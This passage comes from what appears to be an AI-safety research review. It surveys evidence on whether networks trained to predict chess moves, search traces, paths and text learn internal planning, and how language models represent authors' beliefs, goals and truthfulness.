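| Allie, search in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 95 |
| Allie, constant search | 80 | 166 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 |
| Maia, no search | 146 | 336 |

Without search, Allie roughly matched opponents rated below 2100 but did badly against strong ones. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at a level of 2136 without search and 2528 when it searched in proportion to thinking time. So a network can predict most of a strong player's moves and still play much worse than that player.

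### Newer networks and elite players

Improving the network has since raised accuracy more than adding search did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which uses no search and treats each square of the board as a token. It predicted 57.1% of moves on the positions used to test Allie, with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. A version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%. GPT-3.5, reading the moves as text, had scored 53.7%, beating the original Maia networks.

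The case for search is stronger for the world's best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a version of Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 proposes 16 moves, Stockfish searches and scores them, and a small network trained on human games uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Log loss was 4.3% lower than with Maia-3 alone for players rated 2800 to 2900, 11.9% lower for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 21.9% lower for those above 3000. Accuracy for the top group rose from 61.1% to 68.2%.

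Some of this gain could have come from the extra training, so Carlson also trained smaller-scale versions on identical data with and without Stockfish's scores. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. Adding the scores reduced the loss by a further 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the three groups. Below 2800, the full system improved on Maia-3 by less than 1%, but this is weak evidence about search because Carlson ran Stockfish on few of those positions.

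Stockfish's scores helped most when they showed that Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. In those positions, the scores cut the prediction loss by 41%. When players chose something other than Stockfish's top move, the scores made the predictions about 4% worse.

The largest figures warrant caution. Maia-3 had learned from few games by players rated above 2600, so search may partly make up for missing data. The group above 3000 contained only 105 people. Carlson removed known bots and cheaters, but any undetected players who used engines would make Stockfish look more useful than it is.

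Carlson found a smaller benefit from search in Go, but it is harder to explain away. Search reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for games from 2025, and it made almost no difference for strong amateurs. Professionals in the earlier games could not have learned their moves from today's Go programs, so the gain probably reflects their own calculation.

Matilda is also a working example of the contained planning view. Stockfish plans far better than any human player, and the small network has learned how much weight to give Stockfish's scores when predicting human moves. The system's output is still a forecast of a person's move. But Carlson separated the planner from the predictor by hand, and a network that learned to plan during training might not keep them as separate.

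### Planning models of four-in-a-row

Psychologists have instead built explicit models of how people plan and tested how well the models predict people's moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a version of tic-tac-toe played on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. Their model scores positions by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising line first and discards low-scoring moves. It also leaves out some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. When they fitted the model to people's moves, they found that better players planned more deeply. In an earlier version of the work, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) also checked the model against response times and eye movements, so the evidence that people plan in this game doesn't depend on their moves alone.

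Even so, a neural network with no search program predicts these players' moves better. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) used 10.9 million games from a phone app. The planning model predicted 34.9% of moves in the test games, with a log loss of 2.17, while the network predicted 41.7%, with a log loss of 1.87.

Kuperwajs and colleagues then looked for positions where the network's and the planning model's predictions differed most. In some, players followed habits with no strategic purpose, such as opening in the upper left corner, which a network can learn from examples but a planning model has no basis for predicting. Others exposed a flaw in the planning model, which sometimes discarded a defensive move before exploring it and so failed to block an opponent who was about to win. Giving more weight to such threats closed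 about a tenth of the gap in log loss.

The comparison is a slightly unfair test of planning. The planning model used a short list of patterns that researchers chose by hand, with the same settings for more than a million people. The network was far more flexible and had up to 80 hidden layers, so it may have learned some planning too. Still, the result shows that a model can include the right kind of process and predict worse than a network that has learned people's habits in detail.

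People may also plan very little when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) found that a model that searched one move ahead fitted people's behaviour slightly better than one that searched three moves ahead, although the difference largely disappeared near the end of a game. Adding deep search to a predictor of beginners' moves would therefore model planning that beginners mostly don't do.

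### Search inside the network

In all these games, networks without added search achieved most of the accuracy, and search helped more when the players were stronger or had longer to think. This fits the shortcut view for weak and hurried players. For the strongest players, it supports the claim that a more accurate predictor has to do some of their planning, or at least have access to the results of that planning.

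But the experiments measure only the value of adding search to a network that may already look ahead within its layers. Monroe and colleagues note that other researchers have found such look-ahead in a network from the chess project Leela. If Maia-3 does this too, a small gain from adding search might mean that the network had already done most of the useful planning, not that planning was unnecessary. Stockfish's scores still helped a lot with elite players, so any planning the network does must fall short of what predicting their moves requires.

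It is also hard to know how much search would improve predictions of text. Planning probably matters for a smaller share of tokens than of chess moves, since spelling and grammar determine many tokens. But most of these chess players had only a few seconds per move, and authors often have much longer to plan.

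## What networks learn when trained to imitate search

When researchers train a network on the output of a search program, they know that search produced every target, whereas nobody can say exactly how much planning went into each move of a human game. Researchers can also choose whether to give the network only the program's conclusions or also the steps that led to them.

### Chess without search

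In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the results of the chess engine Stockfish's searches, without showing it the search steps. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, receives a position and a move and predicts which of 128 ranges Stockfish's estimate falls in. To play, a simple program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted value, without itself searching through the opponent's replies.

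This system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the Stockfish setting that supplied its training data.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299, while that Stockfish setting reached 2713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings against people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on, which matters because the network is bad at finishing games it is winning. It receives only the current position, so it can't remember a plan, and its training data gave every forced win the same value, 100%. When it has several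 ways to win, it may switch between them until it makes a mistake. It also can't tell when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

Ruoss and colleagues added fixes for both problems. When the network's top five moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from search, though only in positions that were already won.

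We would expect these weaknesses from stored judgement, a good sense of what each move is worth without a plan connecting one move to the next. But the network might still work out each value by looking ahead internally. A deeper network could run more steps of a search, so Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles, those with eight solved 79.5% and those with 16 solved 81.3%. Using 32 layers didn't help further, and four layers did worse than two. Depth seems to matter up to a point, but many calculations other than search also need it.

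### Look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with tree search. The study used the network without the search, so it chose each move in one forward pass. Its developers had also trained it to match the results of tree searches, which were run by an earlier model. The network has 15 layers and treats each square as a token, so researchers can test what information it holds at a particular square.

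Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that rules of thumb would get wrong by filtering 900,000 puzzles down to about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move, the third in the sequence, should affect whether it chooses the knight's move.

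They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran the network on the altered position and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with the recorded ones. If this changed the output a lot, the network must have been using information at that square.

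Patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, patching even the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. A single number in that head controls how much information passes between those two squares. Setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. The effect was usually far larger than that of setting the head's other 4,095 such numbers to zero together.

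Another method, probing, trains a small separate model on a network's activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. The probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the answer itself. Probing can't show that a network uses the information it contains, which is why the patching results matter.

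This is good evidence that a network trained to match a planner's choices can learn some of the planner's look-ahead, in a game far more complicated than most laboratory tasks. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. They didn't test whether the network compares lines, as a search does, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that a chess network compares lines of play. In 609 puzzles, the network was about equally likely to choose either of two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as we would expect if it chose partly by where each line leads.

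Cruz also tested how far ahead the network looks. Probes could recover a little information about the seventh move, the player's fourth from the current position, but their accuracy fell with distance. The head in layer 12 seemed to carry information about later moves in the same way when those moves formed a similar pattern of squares. This suggests a partly general mechanism, although other heads mattered more in some kinds of position. Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Still, the network represents alternative moves and their continuations, and altering these representations changes the move it chooses, so it probably runs something like a shallow search in at least some positions.

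### Checkmates found and discarded

A network that looks ahead may not output the best move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each layer of the same Leela network directly to its output stage, which shows what move the network would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move.

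Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", in which the network could find the rest of the solution once it was given the first move. Nearly half ended in checkmate. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Patching and probing gave similar results to those in puzzles the network solved, so its look-ahead seemed to be working. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of the puzzles.

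The later layers seemed to favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues altered layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

The training targets don't seem to be the cause. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces such targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Cautious moves probably work well in most of the positions the network trained on, and the network also favors them in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

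So even if researchers find a planner inside a predictor, they can't assume it determines what the predictor does. The inner optimizer view requires the planner to control the network's behaviour, but here a habit sometimes overrides the look-ahead. A predictor that makes habitual mistakes may also still contain a planner, so the shortcut view is harder to confirm from behaviour alone.

### Learning from the steps of a search

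Other researchers have trained networks on the search itself. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used A\*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A\* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored from, and always continues from the one with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. The researchers wrote out each step as tokens, including these distances. They trained some transformers on the steps followed by the solution, and others on the solution alone.

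On 200 new Sokoban puzzles, they measured how often each network found a shortest solution:

| Parameters | Trained on solutions only | Trained on steps and solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 45 million | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| 175 million | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| 757 million | 92.2% | not tested |

Training on A\*'s steps helped about as much as making the network four times larger. The benefit was greater in mazes when training data were scarce. These networks could also copy A\*, writing thousands of tokens without an error in more than 90% of the test mazes.

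Lehnert and colleagues then used selection to improve the search that the 45-million-parameter network had learned by imitation. They had it write 32 attempts at each training puzzle and trained it further on those that reached a shortest solution in fewer tokens than the original example. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, found a shortest solution for 93.7% of the test puzzles and used 26.8% fewer steps than A\* on the puzzles it solved optimally.

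Networks can also learn from searches that fail. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, a player can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98. They wrote out 500,000 searches by 12 simple strategies, including their dead ends. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. A network trained on them solved 51% of new problems, while one trained on 500,000 correct solutions without the searching solved 26%.

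The first network didn't copy any one strategy closely. Its overlap with the positions each strategy visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. After further training that rewarded correct answers, versions of it solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original searches had failed to solve. They also solved about 4% of a sample of harder problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

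In both experiments, the search is written out in the text, so a single forward pass only has to predict the search's next step. A predictor can therefore learn to search when its training data contain examples of search, but Gandhi and colleagues point out that most training text records only the outcome of people's decisions.

### Imitating a learner

A predictor can also imitate an agent that is still learning. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on the complete histories of reinforcement learning programs, from their first attempts to expert performance. In one task, an agent has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9 by 9 room. It observes its own position, but it can locate the goal only by reaching it and receiving a reward. The transformer learned to predict the agent's next action from a record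 of earlier actions, positions and rewards.

A network that predicts a learner well must predict how the learner will improve. When Laskin and colleagues let the trained transformer choose actions in new rooms, it explored, found the goal and used its record of earlier attempts to do better on later ones, while its parameters stayed fixed. It also needed less experience than the program it had imitated. In a harder task with an invisible key and door, it did nearly as well as possible, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations.

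The same method mostly failed when the data contained only expert behaviour, because an expert who already knows where the goal is doesn't need to explore. The network's context also had to be long enough to include improvement from one attempt to the next. In the key-and-door task, a context covering two to four attempts was enough for the network to learn a nearly optimal method.

These results bear on Byrnes's claim that a model can't imitate human learning well enough to keep inventing new fields. Laskin and colleagues show that a network can pick up a learning process from prediction alone. But their task, finding a square in a small room, is far easier than inventing a field, and ordinary text rarely records someone's learning as completely as their training data did.

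### Finding paths in one pass

Small path-finding tasks let researchers trace a network's method in much more detail than chess does. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on branching trees of 16 points. Each training example listed a tree's links in random order, named a goal at the tip of a branch, and gave the correct path from the root to the goal. The network learned by predicting the next token, and the examples included no search steps. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

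The first layer combines the two ends of each link. The later layers start at the goal and trace the path back towards the root, one link per layer, until they reach the branch the path should take next. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head with its output for another tree. If the head in layer three stores the point two links above the goal, its output for any tree with the same point in that position should work equally well. These replacements preserved almost all of the network's performance on paths of up to five links, the longest it can trace this way.

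For longer paths, the network also works on other parts of the tree in parallel, stores the results at tokens it no longer needs, and then joins them. If this isn't enough, it uses a shortcut, favouring neighbouring points that lead to further points over those that are dead ends.

Training on prediction alone clearly gave Brinkmann and colleagues' network an algorithm, but it isn't quite search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that moving forwards through a tree is harder than moving backwards, because a point may have several branches below it but only one link above it. Climbing from the goal therefore involves no choices. The network reaches the goal mainly without comparing alternatives, so its main method doesn't make it an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it works out which step leads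 to a goal.

### When the data hide the decision

Ordinary training can fail on a slightly different graph. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan used a graph with several arms that start at the same point. The network has to write the path from that point to a goal at the end of one arm. A person could solve this easily by tracing back from the goal, but networks failed to learn the correct first step.

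During training, the network predicts each step after receiving all the correct earlier ones. Once it has the first step, it can predict the rest by following the only link onwards, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues. With five arms, a network that guesses the first step and then follows the arm has a loss of 2.3 bits on the first step and almost none on the rest.

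The network could still remove those 2.3 bits by learning to trace back from the goal. But the cheat accounts for all the later steps, so the network can learn to do this only from the first step. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), this leaves too weak a training signal for the decision that matters most. Some networks learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan disabled the cheat by hiding the correct earlier steps during training. However, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding these steps didn't work consistently, so the cheat may not be the only obstacle.

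Brinkmann and colleagues' network may have succeeded with the same kind of training because a path through their trees can involve several decisions at different distances from the goal. Near the end of the path, the network needs to climb only one link to choose the right branch, and it can extend this method to earlier decisions. In the graph with arms, the only decision is at the start, so the network has no easier ones to learn from.

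Many plans in human writing may resemble the graph with arms, because the opening lines often reveal the plan. But authors also make many smaller decisions, including some whose purpose becomes clear a few words later. A network might learn short-range planning from these, even if it learns very little from the largest decisions.

### Larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also found that the mix of training examples matters for path-finding. With the right mix, transformers learned to search a graph for connections between points. They learned to record the set of points reachable from each point, and to merge these sets from layer to layer. But they had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and neither making the networks larger nor letting them write intermediate steps solved this.

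*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* gives part of the explanation, which is that training on examples beyond a network's capacity encourages it to rely on heuristics. A simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs whose most distant connected points are up to 3^L links apart, so two layers can cover nine links. Training on harder graphs leads it to learn a rule based on how many links each point has. Removing these graphs from the training data led ordinary transformers to learn the exact algorithm too.

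*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proves a similar result for depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up to try another. A two-layer transformer can learn this method from suitably chosen examples, using an idealized form of gradient descent, and apply it to new graphs. The proof answers part of Hubinger and colleagues' worry about reachability by showing that gradient descent can reach a search procedure. It doesn't show that ordinary text contains suitable examples.

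### What decides between search and stored judgement

The networks in these experiments were all trained on targets that some planner or search program could produce, but they learned very different methods. A written search is the easiest to learn because the network can learn each step separately. When the data contain only conclusions, a network seems more likely to develop internal look-ahead if simple rules often fail, a few steps are enough to find the answer, and easier examples prepare it for harder ones. If good judgement about the current position is usually enough, training is less likely to favour look-ahead. If the necessary steps exceed the network's depth, or the data reveal them, as in the graph with arms, the network may learn neither search nor good judgement about the decision that matters.

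Chess networks probably combine look-ahead with stored judgement, and language models may do the same. If they do, we would expect a model trained to predict human authors to learn some short-range planning alongside many habits, which supports a limited version of the claim that models learn to plan from planners' text. We can't tell from these experiments how much such planning contributes to predicting ordinary text.

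An internal search for another system's best move doesn't show that a network has the goal of winning, either. Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates the value of blunders as well as good moves, and it plays well only because a separate program picks the move with the highest estimate. If that program picked the move with the lowest estimate, the same network would help it lose. Leela's network is a less clear case because it directly favours some moves over others. But its developers trained those preferences to match the results of an earlier search, and in the forgotten puzzles it favours other moves over winning ones, even though it estimates that the winning moves lead to better results.

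## How language models represent the beliefs and goals of authors

A network that predicts chess moves doesn't have to infer what the players want, because the rules of chess fix the goal. Authors often leave their aims unstated, and a network would have to infer what an author wants, believes and can do before it could plan on the author's behalf. Researchers probe a network's activations for this information and edit the activations to test whether the network uses it.

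### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that inferring who is writing helps a model predict the next word. A large collection of text has no coherent point of view because its authors disagree, but a single document usually comes from someone with fairly consistent beliefs and aims. If a document begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor has to continue as someone who believed this would, even though the belief is rare and false.

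Andreas claimed that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the models' predictions much as the author's mental states influenced the text.

Andreas illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed both sets, even where the two contradicted each other. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten propositions that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles. A probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles.

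This accuracy may be the best possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition is one token, someone who believes everything will take five propositions in a row from the same set one time in 16, and so look like an author who believes only that set. This affects one article in 48, so even a perfect reader would be right only 98% of the time. The network also used the information about the author's type when writing. When Andreas started it from the average activations for one type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

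Andreas's other evidence came from real text. In 2017, researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive. Fixing this neuron at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In another experiment, researchers changed a model's representation of a beaker to that of an empty one, and the model stopped generating instructions to pour the beaker out.

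A third experiment used questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Because this experiment changed only the prompt, it shows that models respond to clues about an author's aims, but it doesn't show how they represent those aims.

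### Uncertainty about what produced the text

A text rarely shows for certain what kind of author wrote it, so a predictor should keep track of several possibilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using simple artificial sources that move between hidden states. They use "belief state" to mean the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the source's possible states, not something the source believes.

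One example is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and then a 0 or 1 chosen at random. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 0 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit. If another 0 follows, the first must have been the random digit, and the reader now knows where the source is in its cycle.

A good predictor has to store more than the odds for the next digit. Before it reads any digits, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are equally likely again after "01", because the random digit comes next. But "01" also implies that a 0 will follow the random digit, and a network that discarded this information would make a worse prediction one step later.

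Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources with three to five hidden states. For one source, the ideal belief states form a fractal, and a linear map from the network's activations reproduced it. Another source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same odds for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the ideal belief states (R² of 0.95) better than they matched distances between the next-token odds (0.31). For this source, the belief states could be read only from all the layers together. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used these representations to update its predictions.

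Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested this with two interacting agents, each a simple random machine whose outputs became the other's inputs. A transformer trained to predict both agents kept a separate estimate of each one's hidden state, and linear probes recovered these estimates almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the estimate for one agent with the estimate that a different history would have produced. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those an ideal observer would make after the same change, which shows that the network was using the estimates to predict. The replacement worked less well for some of the other pairs of agents they tried.

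Separate estimates also save space. If each agent has three hidden states and one of them has three possible actions, a joint estimate needs up to 26 dimensions, while separate estimates need only 10. A network that predicts a conversation might save space by tracking each speaker separately. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two interleaved sequences can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding separate estimates in a network doesn't show that it has detected anything like two minds. These agents also had no goals to infer.

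### What a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of ordinary human beliefs in language models. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. In the other, she believes the false statement "The milk pitcher contains oat milk."

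In the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, many attention heads contained information about whether a statement about a story was true in that story. Most heads contained no readable information about whether a character believed the statement, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted this with over 80% accuracy.

Mistral mostly failed to use this information in its answers. It correctly answered 95% of questions about a character's belief when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character hadn't, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Zhu and colleagues then shifted Mistral's activations in the direction that marked a statement as believed by the character but false in reality. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell to 85%. The model was correct on both versions of a story 58% of the time, up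 from 31%. Random edits to the activations had almost no effect.

The same experiment on DeepSeek-7B was less convincing. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The edit may mainly have made the model favour the outdated belief whether or not the character had seen the change, whereas in Mistral it seems to have helped the model distinguish the two cases.

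Predicting a story also requires knowing how people will act on their beliefs. The direction that Zhu and colleagues found using questions about beliefs raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of people with false beliefs from 30% to 40%. This suggests that the model uses some of the same computations for both tasks. But the models in the study were often better at identifying a false belief than at predicting how someone would act on it. GPT-4 scored 98% on the first task and 81% on the second, and Claude 2 scored 75% and 36%.

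Newer models do better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the leading ones match people on many tests of reasoning about other minds, but simple changes to a test's format can cause them to fail. They may also correctly state what someone believes and then not act accordingly. These failures are evidence against a fully general ability to reason about other minds, but they don't show that the models lack representations of beliefs, since Mistral had one even when it gave the wrong answer.

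A model might also pass these tests without any mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found a group of attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that detect when a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads contribute to answers about both false beliefs and false photographs, which show a scene that has since changed. A separate group in later layers retrieves the answer.

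This makes success on false-belief tests weaker evidence that a model simulates people. It matters less for the claim that the model tracks what people believe, because a predictor can use the same mechanism it uses for photographs to keep Noor's version of events separate from the true one. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

### Skill and truthfulness

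Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* tested whether a network estimates an author's skill. The network learned only to predict the next character in records of chess games. A probe on its activations distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random parameters, so some of the signal was available without training the network.

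In games from the standard starting position, subtracting Karvonen's skill vector cut the network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while over 98% of its moves were still legal. Many kinds of damage could make a network play worse, so the improvement from adding the vector is better evidence that the network uses its estimate of skill to choose moves.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models also group authors into types, such as those who are usually truthful and those who repeat popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, a probe could use the activations at the end of a question to predict whether the answer would be truthful, but only moderately well. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was about 65%.

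Further training gave stronger evidence. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some questions, the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. But many of the test questions rest on false assumptions, and the right answer is often "no", so the model may have learned partly to be sceptical of such questions. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

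The researchers also trained small networks on invented arithmetic, so that they could control what the simulated authors had in common. Each symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one dataset, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. Networks trained on this dataset correctly predicted how a truthful or untruthful author would use a symbol that the author had never used in training. In another dataset, each author was right about a different set of symbols, and the networks showed no such consistent pattern. A network can therefore learn a general type of author only if the relevant traits tend to occur together in its training data.

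Just before the network answered, probes could recover the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the network was predicting. They did far worse with the result of an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues infer that the network calculates both results and then picks the one that fits the author. This is a small-scale version of what the contained planning view describes, with arithmetic in place of planning. But the evidence comes from probes, and the researchers didn't edit either result to see whether the answer changed.

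Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply a similar idea to a chatbot's own character. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers compare a model's average activations when it does and doesn't display a trait, then add or subtract the difference to strengthen or suppress the trait. This shows that traits can control what a model writes, but it is only indirect evidence about modelling authors, because the researchers specify the trait and the model doesn't infer it from someone's writing.

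### Intentions that the reply ignores

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested whether language models represent the purpose behind a message. In the messages, someone tells a model about a birdhouse they made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and only the opening reveals which the sender wants. Kwon trained probes on some phrasings and tested them on others. The best probes on the activations of six models were right every time, while a classifier that saw only which words appeared did no better than chance.

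Probes were also 99% accurate on two models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so prediction alone seems to be enough for a model to represent this kind of intention. In another test, the sender only implied the purpose, for example by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio. Probes identified the purpose with 87 to 95% accuracy across the six models, although the word-based classifier reached 65%.

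Three of the models often failed to act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, the smallest Qwen model avoided offering unwanted feedback only 65% of the time. Steering its activations raised this to 98%, but only at later layers. At layer 24, where a probe could already identify the sender's intention perfectly, steering had almost no effect.

Kwon's results illustrate the main doubt about probes, that they may find information a network doesn't use. Even editing that information is convincing evidence of its use only if the edit leaves unrelated information alone, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out. Kwon compared the steering with random changes of the same size, and none had as large an effect. However, the same edit also suppressed criticism that senders had explicitly asked for. In one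 model, the share of replies containing such criticism fell from 77% to 7%. When Kwon tested whether senders wanted sympathy or a solution, probes could still detect the intention, but random edits changed the replies as much as the learned one did.

The models were replying to the sender, not predicting what the sender would write next. A reader might offer criticism even while understanding that the writer wanted praise. So neither the failures nor the successful edits show whether the models would use the intention when predicting the sender's next sentence.

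### From an inferred goal to a plan

The closest evidence on planning comes from artificial agents. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls. The records contained the agents' observations and actions, but not their goals. Networks learned from these records to predict the next action, and in some cases the next observation too.

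In a grid world, a probe could identify the location an agent was heading for, with growing confidence as the agent moved. The researchers then left the network unchanged and trained a small add-on for each location to alter the activations between two layers. Switching on these add-ons in the right order made the network visit the locations in turn. It often completed tasks longer than any in its training data, with the locations combined in new orders. The add-ons worked best near the middle of the network, perhaps because later layers turn a destination into individual steps.

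This shows that training on prediction can produce machinery that turns a goal into a long series of suitable actions. It supports the idea of a shared procedure with a changeable goal, and the edits show that the network can use a goal supplied this way. But the add-ons learned from labelled examples of more efficient behaviour and may have contributed some of the skill. The researchers also chose the order of the locations and didn't test whether the network compares possible routes. It might use something like the goal compass in the taxi networks.

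Most evidence from language models concerns goals that the prompt gives the model itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues could often read the next programming task from Qwen's activations before the model began writing the code. They also gave the model examples of an unstated rule, such as pairs of opposites, and had it describe the operation represented in its activations. It named the rule correctly in 36% of cases on average, and over 80% for some rules. So the same attention heads carry some information about goals that the text only implies, but a rule for pairing words is much simpler than an author's plan.

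In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probes recovered plans several steps long from the activations of a model navigating a grid. The activations held more information about later steps before the model wrote out its reasoning, and shifted towards the next action afterwards. These plans were for the model's own task, and the probes don't show whether the model followed them.

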